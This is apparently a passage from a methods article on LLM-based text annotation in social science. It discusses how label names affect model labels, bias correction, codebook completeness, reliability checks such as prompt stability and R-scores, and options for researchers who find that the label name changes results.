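The two names gave estimates 5.5 points apart before the correction and 0.1 points apart after it. Once the estimates are corrected, the choice of name mainly affects the margin of error, which grows as the model's labels differ more from the human ones. A team that wants only a prevalence estimate may find the correction less work than searching for the perfect name.

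The correction assumes that the human labels express the concept the researcher wants to measure. Halterman and Keith (2026) distinguish scoring errors, in which a person or model misapplies a complete definition, from conceptualization errors, in which the definition leaves out something that matters. Corrections like DSL address only scoring errors.

Their simulation estimates the effect of peaceful protests on an outcome such as votes against the government. A peaceful protest raises the outcome by 1 and a violent event lowers it by 5. The complete codebook excludes violent events, while the incomplete one doesn't mention violence, so even a perfect coder labels violent events as protests. Each of 250 repetitions had 1,000 human labels and 10,000 simulated model labels, with error rates up to 20 percent. After the DSL correction, the complete codebook gave unbiased estimates at every error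 rate, and more accurate model labels made them more precise. The incomplete codebook gave biased estimates even when the model made no errors, because the human labels mixed two kinds of event with opposite effects and the correction moved the model's labels towards that mixture. Only the size of the bias depends on the invented effects of violence.

A label name can hide a missing rule in a codebook, as "assassination" did in the BFRS codebook. People and models may both fall back on the everyday meaning of "protest" and agree, in which case neither accuracy nor a correction would reveal the missing rule. Replacing the label name with a placeholder could reveal it.

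Halterman and Keith suggest two ways to judge whether a codebook is complete enough. Experts in the field can check that it covers every feature they consider relevant, such as violence, minimum size and online events. Alternatively, two experts can label texts independently using only the codebook, and if it is complete enough, they should agree almost perfectly. Replacing the label name with a placeholder in the second check, which Halterman and Keith don't propose, would stop the experts from relying on a shared understanding of the name.

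### What existing reliability checks miss

Barrie and colleagues' prompt stability score measures whether a model gives the same labels when the same prompt runs repeatedly, or when its wording changes slightly. It treats each run or wording as if it were a separate human coder and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

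Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability. They tested twelve tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5. They ran each prompt 30 times and generated paraphrases that ranged from very close to garbled. Most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same, but several, including stance towards politicians and the tone of news articles, soon fell below 0.8 when the wording changed. For one survey task, most of the instability came from answers in the wrong format and disappeared once the researchers removed them. All their tests with GPT-3.5 cost about $158, and a small version costs a few dollars.

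The score can detect a fragile prompt but not a misleading label name. The software doesn't change the part of the prompt that specifies the output, so the answer codes stay the same, and a model that always applied the everyday meaning of "protest" could get a perfect score of 1.

A team can adapt the method by treating the run with each label name as a separate coder. In the invented example, the model flags 90 posts under "hateful" and 145 under "Category A". If the 145 include all of the 90, the two runs agree on 94.5 percent of the posts, but alpha is only 0.73. That alpha would signal a problem, but it wouldn't show that in all 55 disagreements the model flagged the post only under "Category A".

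A check on individual texts comes from Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*. For each category, the model answers a yes/no question such as whether a paper's main contribution is a "Technical Advance". The researcher rescales the probabilities of "yes" so that they add up to 1 across the k categories, then calculates the R-score:

R = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/k))

R is zero if the categories are equally probable and rises as one becomes more probable than the others. With three categories, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 0.70, which Li counts as high reliability. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.06, the boundary between low and very low. These thresholds don't carry over to other tasks. With two categories, for example, R can't exceed 0.69, so no answer would count as highly reliable. The rescaling also loses useful information, because a text that seems to fit every category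 equally well gets the same score as one that fits none.

Li also borrowed methods from survey research, such as shuffling the answer options and asking which contributions a paper does *not* make. These methods changed between 5 and 25 percent of the labels that three sizes of Llama 3.1 gave to 816 biomedical papers. With the original labels from the 70-billion-parameter model, papers classed as technical advances received significantly fewer citations than those classed as new findings (p = 0.009), but the difference was close to zero with labels from the reversed question (p = 0.69).

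The R-score helps find texts on which the model is uncertain, but it can miss label-name effects. Each yes/no question contains the category's name, and if that name leads the model to a confident wrong answer, R will be high. Comparing R under several names would show whether one of them makes the model less certain, but not which name produces correct answers.

The closest published design to the six-prompt test is a factorial experiment in *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025). It varied whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or short. The four tasks were toxicity, sentiment, stance on rumours and the framing of news. The published version covers four models, including GPT-4o. The 2024 preprint, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science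 Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, gives detailed figures for the other three and reports 362,928 annotations.

In the preprint, definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 69.5 to 73.1 percent on toxicity and from 53.2 to 67.8 percent on news frames, but made no real difference on rumours. Asking for an explanation had a larger effect on the distribution of labels, raising the share of film reviews that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral from 19.7 to 54.4 percent. A team comparing label names should therefore be consistent about whether it asks for explanations.

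The experiment also shows why results should include invalid answers. When Google's PaLM 2 classified news frames with definitions, fewer than 1 percent of its answers were valid. On valid answers alone, it seemed more accurate with definitions (76.3 percent) than without them (62.1 percent).

Atreja and colleagues can detect the effect of adding a definition, but they never changed a label name. Every version of their toxicity prompt used the word "toxic" in the instruction and "yes" or "no" as the possible answers. They also analysed one feature at a time, whereas a label-name study needs to test whether a definition reduces the effect of the name.

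These checks can each support the six prompts but do not replace them. The reassignment audit can also support them, as can comparing a model's own description of a concept with the written definition.

### What to do if the name matters

Researchers who find a label-name effect have at least four options, and the literature doesn't agree on which is best.

The first option is to keep the informative name. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also adds five keywords and related expressions for each category in its codebook template, including alternative label names and synonyms where relevant. Keeping the name makes sense if it conveys what the researcher means, because removing it would discard useful information. It also follows McLaren and colleagues' advice to give people and models the same instructions. But if a definition deliberately departs from ordinary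 usage, as CAMEO's definition of protest does, synonyms may reinforce the meaning the researcher wants to exclude.

A team can instead adopt the neutral name. The case for this is strong if the evaluative name shifts the threshold and the neutral name matches human labels better on texts that weren't used to choose between them. But if the human coders worked with the evaluative name, it may have influenced their labels too, which would bias the comparison in its favour. To check this, a few coders could relabel some texts under the neutral name. Changing the name partway through a long-running project also breaks comparisons with earlier years unless the team relabels the old texts.

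Rewriting the definition makes sense if placeholders do much worse than neutral names and the errors involve cases that the codebook doesn't cover. Halterman and Keith's simulation supports this option most directly, because neither a different name nor a correction can supply a missing rule. A new definition can change the right answer for some texts, so people have to relabel at least those texts. The team also needs new test texts, or it may write rules that fit only the errors it has already seen.

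The last option is to report the range of results. Baumann and colleagues recommend showing the results of all the configurations tested. Similarly, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) uses a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under many defensible choices, and found that switching language models could change the estimates. Reporting a range is honest when several names seem equally reasonable, and it makes selecting the name with the most exciting result harder. But the range isn't a confidence interval, since all the names may share the same bias and one badly chosen name can widen it.

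If the results show a gap in the definition, the team should rewrite the definition, whichever name it prefers. If the definition is complete and a random sample of human labels is available, the team can keep the name that agrees best with those labels, correct the estimate and report the other names as a check. Without human labels, the team can't tell which name gives better answers, so reporting the range is safest. The team should write down its rule for choosing a remedy before running the six prompts, because choosing one after seeing how each affects the main finding would be another form of LLM hacking.
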